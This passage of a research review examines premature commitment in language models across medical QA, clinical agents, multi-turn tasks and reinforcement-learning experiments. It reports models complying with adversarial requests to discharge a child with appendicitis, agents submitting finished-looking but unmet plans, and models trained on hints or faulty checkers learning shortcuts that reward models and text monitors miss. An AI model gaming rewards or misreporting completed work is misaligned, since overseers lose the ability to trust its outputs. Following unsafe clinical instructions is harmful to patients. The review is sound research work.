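| AfriMed-QA, no correct option | 82 → 66 | 74 → 48 | 53 → 45 | 68 → 47 | 73 → 34 |
| Open-ended health questions | 25 → 19 | 45 → 38 | 34 → 28 | 21 → 16 | 24 → 16 |
| Adversarial requests | 59 → 51 | 91 → 82 | 77 → 62 | 74 → 54 | 90 → 76 |

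On the multiple-choice questions, the rule cut the average rate from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved the most, but it also became less accurate on the intact questions. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy there, so they weren't just abstaining more on every question. The rule added no medical knowledge, which suggests that they could already recognize some of the unanswerable questions but answered them anyway.

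The question format probably explains part of the problem. Exam questions almost always have a correct option, so a model may treat a request for the best answer as a request for the best listed option. Because the patient descriptions were still complete, these questions test whether a model detects that the right answer is missing, rather than whether it waits for more evidence.

### Patients who leave things out

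The open-ended questions are closer to real consultations. Handler and colleagues took 861 of them from HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written scoring criteria. On average, the five models answered prematurely in 30% of cases. That figure includes 250 questions that gave enough information for a direct answer, so answering them directly never counted as premature. The average without them is about 42%.

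Models did worst when the patient left out important details and nothing sounded dangerous. They answered too soon on 73% to 96% of these questions, compared with 5% to 36% when details were missing but the situation might be urgent. Handler and colleagues conclude that the models react to signs of danger rather than to missing information.

The rate for low-risk questions depends on a broad definition, which counts any direct answer that doesn't seek clarification. In one example, a patient described recurrent hand tremors. Grok 3 listed possible causes in detail, gave some interim advice and recommended follow-up care. It could have asked more questions, but it didn't settle on a single cause. The standard prompt also called for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", which does little to encourage questions.

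The adversarial requests, which physicians wrote to provoke unsafe answers, often succeeded even with the safety rule. One described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for notes discharging the child with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied under both prompts, even though some of the responses named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. In those responses, the model identified the right diagnosis but still followed a dangerous instruction, so it misjudged the request rather than committing too early to a diagnosis.

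Claude Opus 4.7 was the most likely of the five models to pick an option when none was correct, but the least likely to give in to an adversarial request, so the results don't point to a single underlying trait.

### Answering while unsure

In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two possible causes of premature closure. A model may be too confident in its diagnosis, or it may have little confidence but answer anyway because its policy favours responding. They recommend testing models on matched questions, with and without the necessary details, and recording both the model's confidence and whether it answered. In Handler's multiple-choice test, the models had to rate their confidence in each response. Low ratings on the questions with no correct option would suggest that the models were unsure but answered anyway.

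Several kinds of training could teach a model to respond regardless:

- **Preference training** could do it if raters mark down answers that avoid the question, as they did in the HH-RLHF data.
- **Outcome reinforcement learning** could do it without any raters. Under Tulu 3's 10-point reward for correct answers, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 2 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing.
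- **Supervised fine-tuning** could do it if the example questions always have an answer and the example responses always give one.

Handler and colleagues tested only finished models, so their results can't show which of these is responsible. The other tests in this section have the same limitation, because none of them compares a model before and after preference training.

### Clinical agents that stop requesting tests

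Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, tested 32 models on 20 difficult cases of blood cancer. Each case had three rounds: the first visit, the first week in hospital and the planning of long-term treatment. In each round, a model could request information one item at a time before it gave a diagnosis and recommended treatment.

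The models made 7.5 requests on average in the first round, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds, but only 26% in the last, where they often skipped genetic results that affect the choice of treatment. Models that obtained more information scored higher overall, with a correlation of 0.69. A more capable model may be better at both requesting tests and interpreting them, so the correlation doesn't prove that asking more would have helped.

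Early mistakes often persisted. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 66% were still not fully right in the third round. Recovery varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early mistakes, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of its 14.

However, these figures are a poor measure of stubbornness, because the third round required a more precise diagnosis. In one case, models correctly diagnosed a bone-marrow disorder in the first round and, given new evidence, correctly changed this to acute myeloid leukaemia in the third. Their score still fell to "partially correct" because they left out details of the leukaemia's classification.

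The models' written reasoning rarely showed obvious haste. The researchers found reasoning errors in only 89 of 1,008 evaluations. The most common were ending the search too soon, premature closure and anchoring. A model can therefore write a sensible explanation of the available evidence but fail to ask for more when it needs it.

Braitsch and colleagues suggest that models may learn this from training on complete case descriptions, in which nobody has to request anything. They also note that a case record could exceed 10,000 tokens by the final round, and that models handle long texts less reliably. Neither explanation involves raters' preferences.

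### Anchoring on the opening symptoms

*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a patient's first complaint steers the rest of a consultation. GPT-5.6 interviewed simulated patients who each had two equally severe conditions. Each patient appeared twice, opening once with symptoms of one condition and once with symptoms of the other. GPT-5.6 identified the condition behind the opening symptoms about twice as often as the other one. Because the researchers swapped the order for the same patients, the result can't be due to one condition being easier to recognise. It resembles the primacy effect that psychologists find in people's first impressions.

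The opening symptoms mattered less when some of them also pointed to the second condition. In a related experiment, GPT-5.6 found the second condition in 37% of cases when the opening symptoms fitted only the first, and in 51% when some fitted both. But it named both conditions in only 27% and 32% of cases, respectively.

Stopping too soon doesn't seem to be the main reason GPT-5.6 misses diagnoses in patients with two conditions. When Kesmen and colleagues made it continue to 20 questions, it still found only 1.3 correct diagnoses per patient on average, and the extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses.

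Giving the model all the evidence at once didn't solve the problem either. In a larger test with patients who had one to four conditions, GPT-5.6 named exactly the right set in 8% of interviews and in 11% of cases where it was given the complete record. A simple statistical model recovered at least 79% of the sets from the same records, so the records contained enough information. GPT-5.6 evidently has trouble combining evidence for several conditions, even when it doesn't have to decide what to ask. Across the six models in the study, low scores for patients with a single condition often came from adding wrong diagnoses to the right one, which doesn't suggest that the models settled on one answer too soon.

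### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Ordinary users also leave out details and supply them later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. In one of the original problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. He loses 8 an hour, so he gains 12 and needs 5 hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers one message too soon will get 3 hours.

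Laban and colleagues gave 15 models instructions in pieces, without telling them that more information was coming. The models scored 39% lower on average than when they received the full instructions at once. When the same pieces came in a single message, the models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

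On the programming and mathematics tasks, models scored 30.9 out of 100 when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. On the other four tasks, they usually attempted an answer straight away.

This comparison may exaggerate the harm of answering early. Each conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer. If the researchers measured progress as a share of the messages actually exchanged, a correct first answer would always count as late, because it ended the conversation.

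A test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gives better evidence that the earlier exchange does harm. After giving the instruction in pieces over a conversation, the user repeated every piece in one final message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, compared with 90.9 when it received all the pieces at once with no earlier conversation. GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5 and 84.4. The models had the complete instruction in both conditions, so something in the earlier exchange must have lowered their scores. The gap is more striking because each conversation gets credit for its best answer, as Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain in the conference version of the paper.

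The models' own wrong attempts are a likely cause. Correct programs written in split conversations were on average 27% longer than correct programs written from the full instruction. Laban and colleagues think the models build on their earlier attempts without discarding the assumptions behind them. That would be weak revision, but the researchers didn't remove the earlier attempts to test this explanation.

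When Laban's team repeated the test on newer models, from GPT-5 onward, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some of these models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that training models to align with the average user leads them to guess what a typical person would want and give a provisional answer, rather than keep asking for details. Many users may prefer this, since a rough draft can help them see what they forgot to mention. Raters who share that preference could have encouraged the habit. But a provisional answer is harmless only if the model abandons it when the user supplies new details, and the test with the repeated instruction suggests that models often don't.

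Whatever causes the problem, further training can remove most of it. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (*Found in Conversation*, 2026) trained small models to respond to instructions split across messages as they would to complete ones. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

### When an agent settles on an action

An agent, a model that acts in an environment, has to commit to an action at every step. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, in a maze drawn in text. The agent had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It wrote a chain of thought before each move, and the researchers made it choose a direction at many points during that reasoning.

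The model typically settled on its move about halfway through the reasoning. The average probability of its final move rose from 35% in the first tenth to 92% in the last quarter. When the text contained an explicit decision, the forced choice had almost always stabilised before it, typically 523 tokens earlier.

The model committed early, but this doesn't look premature. It could see the whole maze, so it had no more evidence to wait for, and its preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. However, it switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases it still correctly answered all six of the researchers' questions about its current situation.

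A settled preference was also easy to overturn. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the chain of thought saying that the model's second choice was correct, then immediately forced the model to choose a move. If its eventual move had a probability below 70% when the sentence was added, the model always switched to the suggested move. Even when the probability was at least 95%, it switched 62.5% of the time, whereas a neutral sentence changed the choice only 9.6% of the time. However, the model could not reason further before choosing. In normal reasoning, it might have corrected the mistake and switched back.

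### Finished-looking plans with unmet requirements

An agent on a longer task must also decide when to stop working. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Polished but Unresolved*, studied Qwen3-14B as it planned trips with fixed requirements, such as train times and choice of restaurant. The model often submitted an itinerary that looked complete but didn't meet the requirements.

The researchers trained a probe on the model's activations to distinguish these premature submissions from good submissions and from moments when the model kept working productively on unmet requirements. The probe had an AUC of 0.916, so the activations contained a clear signal. Steering the model away from the pattern had a modest effect. When the model was at risk of submitting prematurely, it continued working 38% of the time with steering, compared with 28% without it.

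Listing the unmet requirements in the prompt worked much better. The model then made another tool call 70% of the time, or 87% when the prompt also matched each requirement to a next step. The model may therefore have submitted early because it failed to keep track of the remaining requirements, rather than because of a bias toward finishing. Chen, Liu and colleagues call the internal pattern "late-stage pressure", but they don't claim that it fully explains why the model stops too soon. They also list earlier planning mistakes, missing evidence and tool errors among the possible causes.

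They then combined steering with a prompt that made the model review its progress whenever the probe's score was high. This raised Qwen3-14B's average score on the travel tasks from 19.0% to 22.6%. But the model didn't produce any plan that met every requirement, so premature submission was only part of its difficulty.

Preference training could encourage such submissions if raters judge a plan by how finished it looks without checking every train time. Chen, Liu and colleagues did not test this, but they also used OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, a model from the Olmo 3 family. Giving the same travel tasks to Olmo checkpoints from before and after preference training would show whether the later one is quicker to submit an unfinished plan.

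## Training experiments that raise or lower early commitment

In 2026, several groups tested what causes early commitment by changing the reward a model trains on and measuring how its reasoning changed. They used outcome rewards, faulty checkers and rewards for committing later. None trained on human preferences, so their experiments test rival explanations for early commitment rather than whether preference training causes it.

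### Early confidence and flawed reasoning

Gai and colleagues first looked for a link between early confidence and bad reasoning. They cut each chain of thought at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and made the model answer several times at each point. They measured confidence as the share of these answers that matched the model's final answer. They then calculated the rank correlation between confidence and position in the chain, which is 1 if confidence rises at every cut and near 0 if it shows no trend. They classed chains with a correlation below 0.4 as confident too early.

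The reasoning chains came from two 32-billion-parameter models, one instruction-tuned and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI's o3-mini then checked every statement in them for flaws such as contradictions and ignored evidence.

| Test | Flaws per chain, early confidence | Flaws per chain, gradual confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT (law-school admission) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
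| MuSR (murder mysteries and similar puzzles) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The difference is large only on CSQA, and on MuSR it reverses at some other cut-offs. Wrong answers don't fully explain the difference, because even among correct CSQA answers, o3-mini found flaws in 10.0% of the early-confidence chains and 4.8% of the others.

The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning. One CSQA question asks what committing murder could prevent someone from doing. The model wrote that murder doesn't prevent people from going to jail and probably causes it, then chose "go to jail". But some flagged flaws look like false alarms. Another question asks which idea a man called James might not like. The model wrote that James would probably favour one option and chose a different one. Gai and colleagues count this as a contradiction, but the question asks what James would dislike, so the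 model was right to reject an option he would favour.

The link is also only a correlation. If a model already has its answer, the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning it then writes, so that reasoning may be careless even when the answer is right.

### What outcome rewards did to reasoning

To see how early confidence develops, Gai and colleagues used outcome rewards to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small base model, on Countdown, a task where the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. For example, it can reach 936 from 467, 55 and 524 with (467 + 524) − 55.

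At some points in training, the model stopped reasoning. Asked to make 406 from four numbers, it answered with a single equation that equals 504. When Gai and colleagues told one such checkpoint to verbalise its thinking, it solved 59 of 100 problems, and its reasoning contained 169 flaws. A checkpoint that reasoned normally solved 98, with 2 flaws. By the researchers' measure, the first checkpoint was confident too early in 55% of its reasoning chains, compared with 24% for the second.

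Those two percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. For Countdown, Gai and colleagues measured agreement with the correct answer instead of the model's own answer. A chain that never gets near the correct answer has a flat trajectory at zero, so it would count as confident too early even if the model never settled on anything. If all the wrong chains were counted this way, then 14 of the first checkpoint's 59 correct chains (24%) and 22 of the second's 98 (22%) were confident too early, which is nearly the same share. The missing reasoning is better evidence, since a model that writes only an equation has committed before working anything out.

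A broader experiment gives a mixed picture. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 separate tasks. Their measure of how much the reasoning matters compares $p_k$, the probability of the model's answer after the first $k$ tokens of reasoning, with $p_T$, its probability after all $T$ of them:

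$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k\,\|\,p_T)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) is zero when the two probabilities are equal, so a score near zero means the model already had its answer at the start. Outcome training lowered the score on 19 of the 40 tasks, and 18 tasks ended below 0.1. The score rose on others, including Countdown.

The low scores were partly harmless, since on tasks where the reasoning ended up both unimportant and uninformative, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about five percentage points better on average. But on eight such tasks, Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by o3-mini, without the final answers. With 64 or more examples per task, the score then rose to about 0.4 during outcome training instead of falling to 0.05, and accuracy reached roughly 50% to 63% instead of about 30%. So reasoning could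 have helped on those tasks, but outcome training alone hadn't taught the model to reason usefully.

Gai and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both studies. It depends on "reasoning utility", which is how much accuracy gradual reasoning adds over early commitment, and "reasoning accessibility", which is how likely the model is to reason gradually at the start of training. Outcome training can only reinforce what the model already writes. Gradual reasoning may be the only approach that works on very hard problems, but if the model rarely produces it, training has little to reinforce and the model ends up guessing. They tested this on four versions of Countdown. Of two versions with similar utility, the one with higher accessibility ended with less early confidence. Of two with similar accessibility, the one with higher utility ended with less. These are only two comparisons, but Yu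 and colleagues found a consistent pattern across a larger set of tasks, where reasoning tended to matter more after training if it had mattered more before (a correlation of 0.40).

Other studies also find that outcome training has no single effect on reasoning. *RFEval* (2026) compares base, SFT-only and reinforcement-learned versions of two model families, including Olmo 3, and finds that reinforcement learning can make the written reasoning a less faithful account of the answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that outcome training can make reasoning easier to monitor, but that this depends on the training data and doesn't happen because the model relies more on its reasoning.

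### Hints and a faulty checker

In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang and colleagues gave three models, each with 3 or 4 billion parameters, ways to get rewarded on mathematics and programming questions without reasoning.

- In the explicit-hint setting, the prompt stated the correct answer and attributed it to a Stanford professor.
- In the hidden-hint setting, the model trained on mathematics questions whose index number was the answer, or on programming questions with the answer placed unannounced at the start.
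- In the faulty-checker setting, training also rewarded any multiple of 5 in mathematics and any answer containing a 2 in programming.

An answer counted as a shortcut if it passed only because of the hint or the fault. Zhang and colleagues forced an answer after each step and measured how concentrated the model's probabilities were on a few possible first tokens. They compared the areas under the resulting confidence trajectories. On mathematics, a random shortcut answer had the larger area 78% to 83% of the time with explicit hints, 86% to 94% with hidden hints and 90% to 95% with the faulty checker. On programming, where answers are longer and harder to judge by their first token, the figures ranged from 64% to 77%.

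The last two settings show that outcome rewards can teach a model to commit early without any human ratings. They provide little evidence about how often this happens in practice, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the answer available before the reasoning began. All three starting models were also instruction-tuned, so earlier training, possibly on preferences, may have made early commitment easier to learn.

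GPT-4o, which read only the text of the reasoning, was worse than the confidence measure at spotting shortcuts in every setting. A human rater would also see only that text. Raters could therefore unknowingly reward an answer that a model had settled on in advance.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models favour answers reached by shortcuts, using two leading models from the Skywork family. They collected equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, half reached by shortcuts and half by reasoning, and accepted those that the models scored above a threshold. The share of accepted answers that were correct was higher than the share reached by genuine reasoning, by 9.4 percentage points in mathematics and 7.15 in programming. They conclude that reward models favour shortcut answers because these read more fluently.

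The gap supports the view that these reward models often fail to detect shortcuts, but it doesn't establish that they prefer them. A perfect judge of correctness would show a gap of 50 points, because it would accept every correct answer and half of those were shortcuts. To correct the scores, Zhang and colleagues added a sentence to suspicious answers warning that the response probably didn't match the model's internal decision-making. This raised the share of genuine reasoning among the accepted answers without lowering accuracy, and a plain warning worked better than one with a percentage. They did not train a language model on the corrected scores.

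### Model size

Larger models may commit earlier whatever their training. Gai and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions before applying any reinforcement learning themselves. The share of reasoning chains with early confidence rose with model size at every cut-off, both overall and among correct answers. They describe all three as base models, which would rule out preference training as the cause. However, for the training runs on the same benchmark, their appendix lists only the 4-billion-parameter model under a base-model name, so the other two may not be base models.

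The most obvious explanation is that larger models know more chemistry, and restricting the comparison to correct answers doesn't rule that out. Boppana and colleagues explain a similar trend on MMLU the same way.

Larger models seem to reach answers earlier on questions they can answer from memory, but to depend more on their written reasoning when they have to calculate. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) tests 25 open models on tracking a series of swaps, changing a step in each model's written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes with it. Larger models followed their written steps more closely, largely because they were better at the task. With four or more swaps, even the capable models could not solve it without writing the steps down.

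The same study compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen3. Their reliance on the written steps differed by at most 0.03 at sizes of 4 billion parameters or more. This is evidence against a large effect of post-training on tasks of this kind, though the comparison doesn't isolate preference training or measure when the models settled on an answer.

### A reward for rising confidence

PPO-M and PPO-C changed the confidence that models state after answering, whereas Gai and colleagues tried to change confidence during the reasoning. Their method, progressive confidence shaping, adds a term to the GRPO algorithm. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and calculates an advantage for each, $A_i=(r_i-\mu)/\sigma$, where $r_i$ is the answer's reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage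 more probable and those with a negative one less probable.

For the extra term, Gai and colleagues cut each chain at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. At each cut they measured $c_k$, the share of forced answers that were correct, and changed the advantage to

$$\tilde A_i=A_i-\eta\sum_{k=1}^{6}w_k c_k,\qquad w=(0.5,\;0.3,\;0.1,\;-0.1,\;-0.3,\;-0.5)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the term. The weights add up to zero, so a flat trajectory scores 0 at any height. One that rises evenly from 0 to 1 scores

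$$0+0.06+0.04-0.06-0.24-0.50=-0.70$$

and because training subtracts the score, this becomes a bonus of $0.70\eta$. The table applies the formula to five possible trajectories.

| Share of correct forced answers at the six cuts | Score | Change to the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 (right throughout) | 0 | none |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 (never right) | 0 | none |
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 (even rise) | −0.70 | bonus of 0.70η |
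| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 (sudden jump halfway) | −0.90 | bonus of 0.90η |
| 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 (even fall) | +0.70 | penalty of 0.70η |

The formula gives a higher reward for a sudden jump to the correct answer halfway through the chain than for gradual progress toward it.

The next table compares ordinary outcome training with the shaped version. It shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt or, for the two competitions, at least once in 64 attempts.

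| Task | Model | Ordinary | Shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, hard | Qwen2.5-3B | 19.1 | 61.1 |
| Countdown, easy | Qwen2.5-3B | 79.2 | 81.4 |
| Science questions (SciQA) | Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5 | 72.6 |
| Science questions (SciQA) | Qwen3-4B | 73.9 | 76.8 |
| Science questions (SciQA) | Qwen3-8B | 71.7 | 77.5 |
| Hard mathematics (DAPO) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.2 | 35.1 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.7 | 43.3 |
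| HMMT 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 10.0 | 16.7 |

The reasoning improved too. On hard Countdown problems, the share of chains with at least one flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5% overall, and from 23.5% to 9.2% among chains that reached a correct answer.

Only the gain on hard Countdown is large, and its size is uncertain. The paper's appendix reports a score of about 30% with ordinary training on that task, rather than 19.1%, which would reduce the gain from 42 points to about 31. The two competitions have 30 problems each, so each gain amounts to two more problems solved. Gai and colleagues also used HMMT scores to choose which checkpoint to test. The largest model gained the most on the science questions, but it had more room to improve because it had scored lower than the middle-sized model with ordinary training.

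### What the bonus pays for

The shaping term can help by discouraging early answers and by giving credit for partial progress. A chain that ends in a wrong answer still earns a bonus if some of its later forced answers were right. On problems that a model rarely solves, that credit may help whether or not the model commits early. To separate the two effects, Gai and colleagues applied the term only to chains with a correct final answer. Accuracy on hard Countdown still rose by 24.0 points over ordinary training, a little more than half the gain from applying the term to all chains.

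That is the best evidence that early commitment itself was hurting the model's performance, but it is hard to reconcile with how small the bonus was. On hard Countdown $\eta$ was 0.01, so the bonus for any chain was at most 0.009. A single correct answer in a group of eight has an advantage of about 2.5, so the shaping term is negligible unless all eight answers are right or all are wrong, when the ordinary advantages are zero. If the test on correct chains used the same setting, the term had an appreciable effect only in groups where every answer was correct, which should be rare on a task this hard. Repeated training runs would show how much of the gain is due to chance.

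The term also does not directly discourage the most harmful kind of early commitment, in which a model settles on a wrong answer in its first line and defends it to the end. None of that model's forced answers are correct, so its trajectory is zero throughout and it gets no penalty. Results from Zhang and colleagues show how much such a measure can miss. On mathematics questions, answers that exploited the faulty checker had the larger area under the trajectory in only 10% of comparisons when they tracked the probability of the correct answer, but in 94% when they tracked how often the model's own forced answers agreed, whatever those answers were.

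A model that starts with a wrong answer and corrects it earns a bonus, while one that is right from the start does not. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, describes the same flaw in rewards for improvement, which are larger when a model fixes a mistake than when its answer was right throughout. The flaw did not visibly reduce accuracy in Gai and colleagues' tests, but the models had at most 8 billion parameters. A larger model that can recall more answers would earn the bonus less often, and it might learn to delay answers it already had.

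### Rewards that separate early from premature

In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) accepted early answers and tried to remove the redundant reasoning that follows. They used forced answering to find the first step at which a model could give the correct answer, and trained a probe to recognise later steps. During outcome training, a correct answer received no reward if the probe classified too much of its reasoning as coming after that point.

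On a set of programming problems, this cut the share of chains flagged by the probe from 26.7% to 7.6%. A simple length penalty raised it to 37.4%, so shorter reasoning isn't necessarily less redundant. The effect on accuracy is unclear. The best result during training improved from 30% to 37%, but the final model solved 18.3% of the 131 test problems, compared with 21.4% after ordinary training. Like the shaping term, the method detects commitment only to correct answers.

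Rewarding a model for waiting only when waiting is justified requires calculating what the evidence supports at each step. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, used simulated games in which a program can do this exactly. In one game, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. After the agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, cups 2 and 4 are equally likely. Their method gives a reward close to 0 for lifting another cup and about −7.4 for guessing cup 4, even if the guess is right. An outcome reward would give a lucky guess the same reward as a well-supported answer.

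The researchers trained three models that can read images, each with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and tested them on the training games, new visual puzzles and simulated kitchen tasks. The table shows what percentage of the models' answers came before they had enough evidence. These percentages were calculated from the published figures, which are shares of all episodes.

| Model | Before training | After outcome training | After evidence-based training |
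|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76 | 73 | 44 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 87 | 89 | 45 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 85 | 86 | 46 |

After outcome training, models answered prematurely about as often as before, and their accuracy fell slightly on average. The evidence-based reward raised accuracy by an average of 17.1 percentage points. Models trained with this reward did better because they gathered more evidence before answering. They were no better at interpreting evidence, and their answers were no more accurate with the same amount of it.

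When Sin and colleagues had the untrained models list the answers they still considered possible, the models committed to an answer on 3% to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and they had listed several. Their premature answers therefore came partly from a failure to act on doubt rather than from overconfidence. After training, the range was 0.1% to 2.2%, but two of the three models gave no answer in about 9% of episodes, up from about 1%.

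### When outcome training teaches backtracking

Outcome rewards can also teach a model to abandon a bad start. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, prove this in a simplified setting that treats reasoning as a walk through a maze. The starting point leads to a fork with $W$ branches. Each branch has $K$ sections in a row, and each section has $L$ parallel paths. One branch contains the target, and the others end in dead ends. The walker chooses each move based only on its previous move.

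Supervised fine-tuning on perfect solutions teaches the walker to keep going forward. These solutions contain no wrong branches, so training doesn't change how the walker behaves on the way back. With $L=5$, a walker that has just backed out of a section faces six exits, five of which lead forward again. If it takes one of those five, it walks to the dead end and has to start backing out again. The expected search time therefore grows in proportion to $WL^K$.

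For outcome training, Wei and Kim give the walker a reward of 1 for reaching the target, minus a penalty for each step. The walker now trains on its own failed attempts. Because wandering in a wrong branch adds to the penalty, it learns to walk straight back to the fork once it has turned round, and its search time grows only in proportion to $WK$. In a simulation with 15 branches of 15 sections and five parallel paths, the search time settled at about 900 steps. The corresponding term for the fine-tuned walker, $WL^K$, is about 460 billion.

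Wei and Kim also prove that a model fine-tuned on the outcome-trained walker's routes, including the wrong turns, learns to backtrack just as efficiently, so the fault lies in the examples rather than in imitation itself. This fits with distilled models learning to recheck their work from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

The maze leaves out the decision that matters most for premature commitment, which is when to stop. The walk ends when the checker confirms that the walker has reached the target, so the walker can never declare a dead end the answer. A language model has to decide for itself when it has finished, and outcome training did not improve that decision in Sin and colleagues' games. The theorem is better evidence about revision than about stopping. It suggests that a reward for correct answers can encourage a model to leave a failed approach, provided that the model explores wrong turns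 in training and can't collect the reward by guessing.

### Where human preferences could still matter

Early commitment can therefore arise without human preferences, so its presence alone is not evidence of what raters like. It appeared in a base model that Gai and colleagues trained only on correct equations, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately produced it with a faulty checker.

But a second cause doesn't rule out the first, and preference training might indirectly affect even models that finish with outcome training. Gai and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both found that the result of outcome training depends on how the model reasons when it begins. Many developers do preference training just before outcome training. If raters' choices made gradual reasoning rarer at that stage, outcome training would have less of it to reinforce. Preference training would instead protect against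 early commitment if those choices made gradual reasoning more common.

An experiment could test this by training copies of one SFT model on different preference data. Some copies would get data favouring decisive reasoning, and others would get data favouring tentative reasoning of equal accuracy. Another copy would skip this stage. Every copy would then get the same outcome training, and the researchers would need to track each model's confidence in its final answer, whether or not the answer was right.

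## Rewards for stated uncertainty and for asking questions

Unlike progressive confidence shaping, some training methods reward parts of the final response, such as a confidence rating, an admission of ignorance or a question to the user. PPO-M and PPO-C based this reward on a reward model's scores. The methods below base it on the correct answer or on what happens later in the conversation.

### Why guessing is free

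As with Tulu 3's reward, a model loses nothing by guessing when a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, because a guess may earn credit and "I don't know" never does. The reward also doesn't depend on how sure the model sounds. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves more generally that when marking is right-or-wrong and abstentions get no credit, some guess always has a chance of being marked correct.

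Outcome training could therefore make a model answer firmly without making it decide early.

One remedy is to penalize wrong answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from earlier work that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. With $t$ at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then scores $p-3(1-p)$ on average, which is better than abstaining only when $p$ is above 0.75.

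Another remedy is to reward abstaining. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives the full reward to any answer that is correct or admits uncertainty. After this training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PoPQA, a test of factual recall. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from about 22% to about 18%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the size of the reward for "I don't know". Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

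### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence in each answer as a number $q$ between 0 and 1. Their method, which they developed at MIT, is called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). It subtracts the squared gap between confidence and correctness, a measure known as the Brier score:

$$R = y-(q-y)^2$$

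where $y$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. The table compares an honest rating with an inflated one.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.9975 | −0.9025 | 0.2375 |

Inflating the rating raises the reward by about 0.16 when the answer is right and lowers it by about 0.54 when the answer is wrong. Under the plain reward of 1 or 0, the average reward would be 0.6 for both ratings.

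If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $q$, the expected reward is $p^2-(q-p)^2$. The model does best by stating $q=p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They trained separate models on mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy in per cent and expected calibration error in percentage points, on the training subject and other question sets.

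| Training subject | Reward | Accuracy, same subject | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error |
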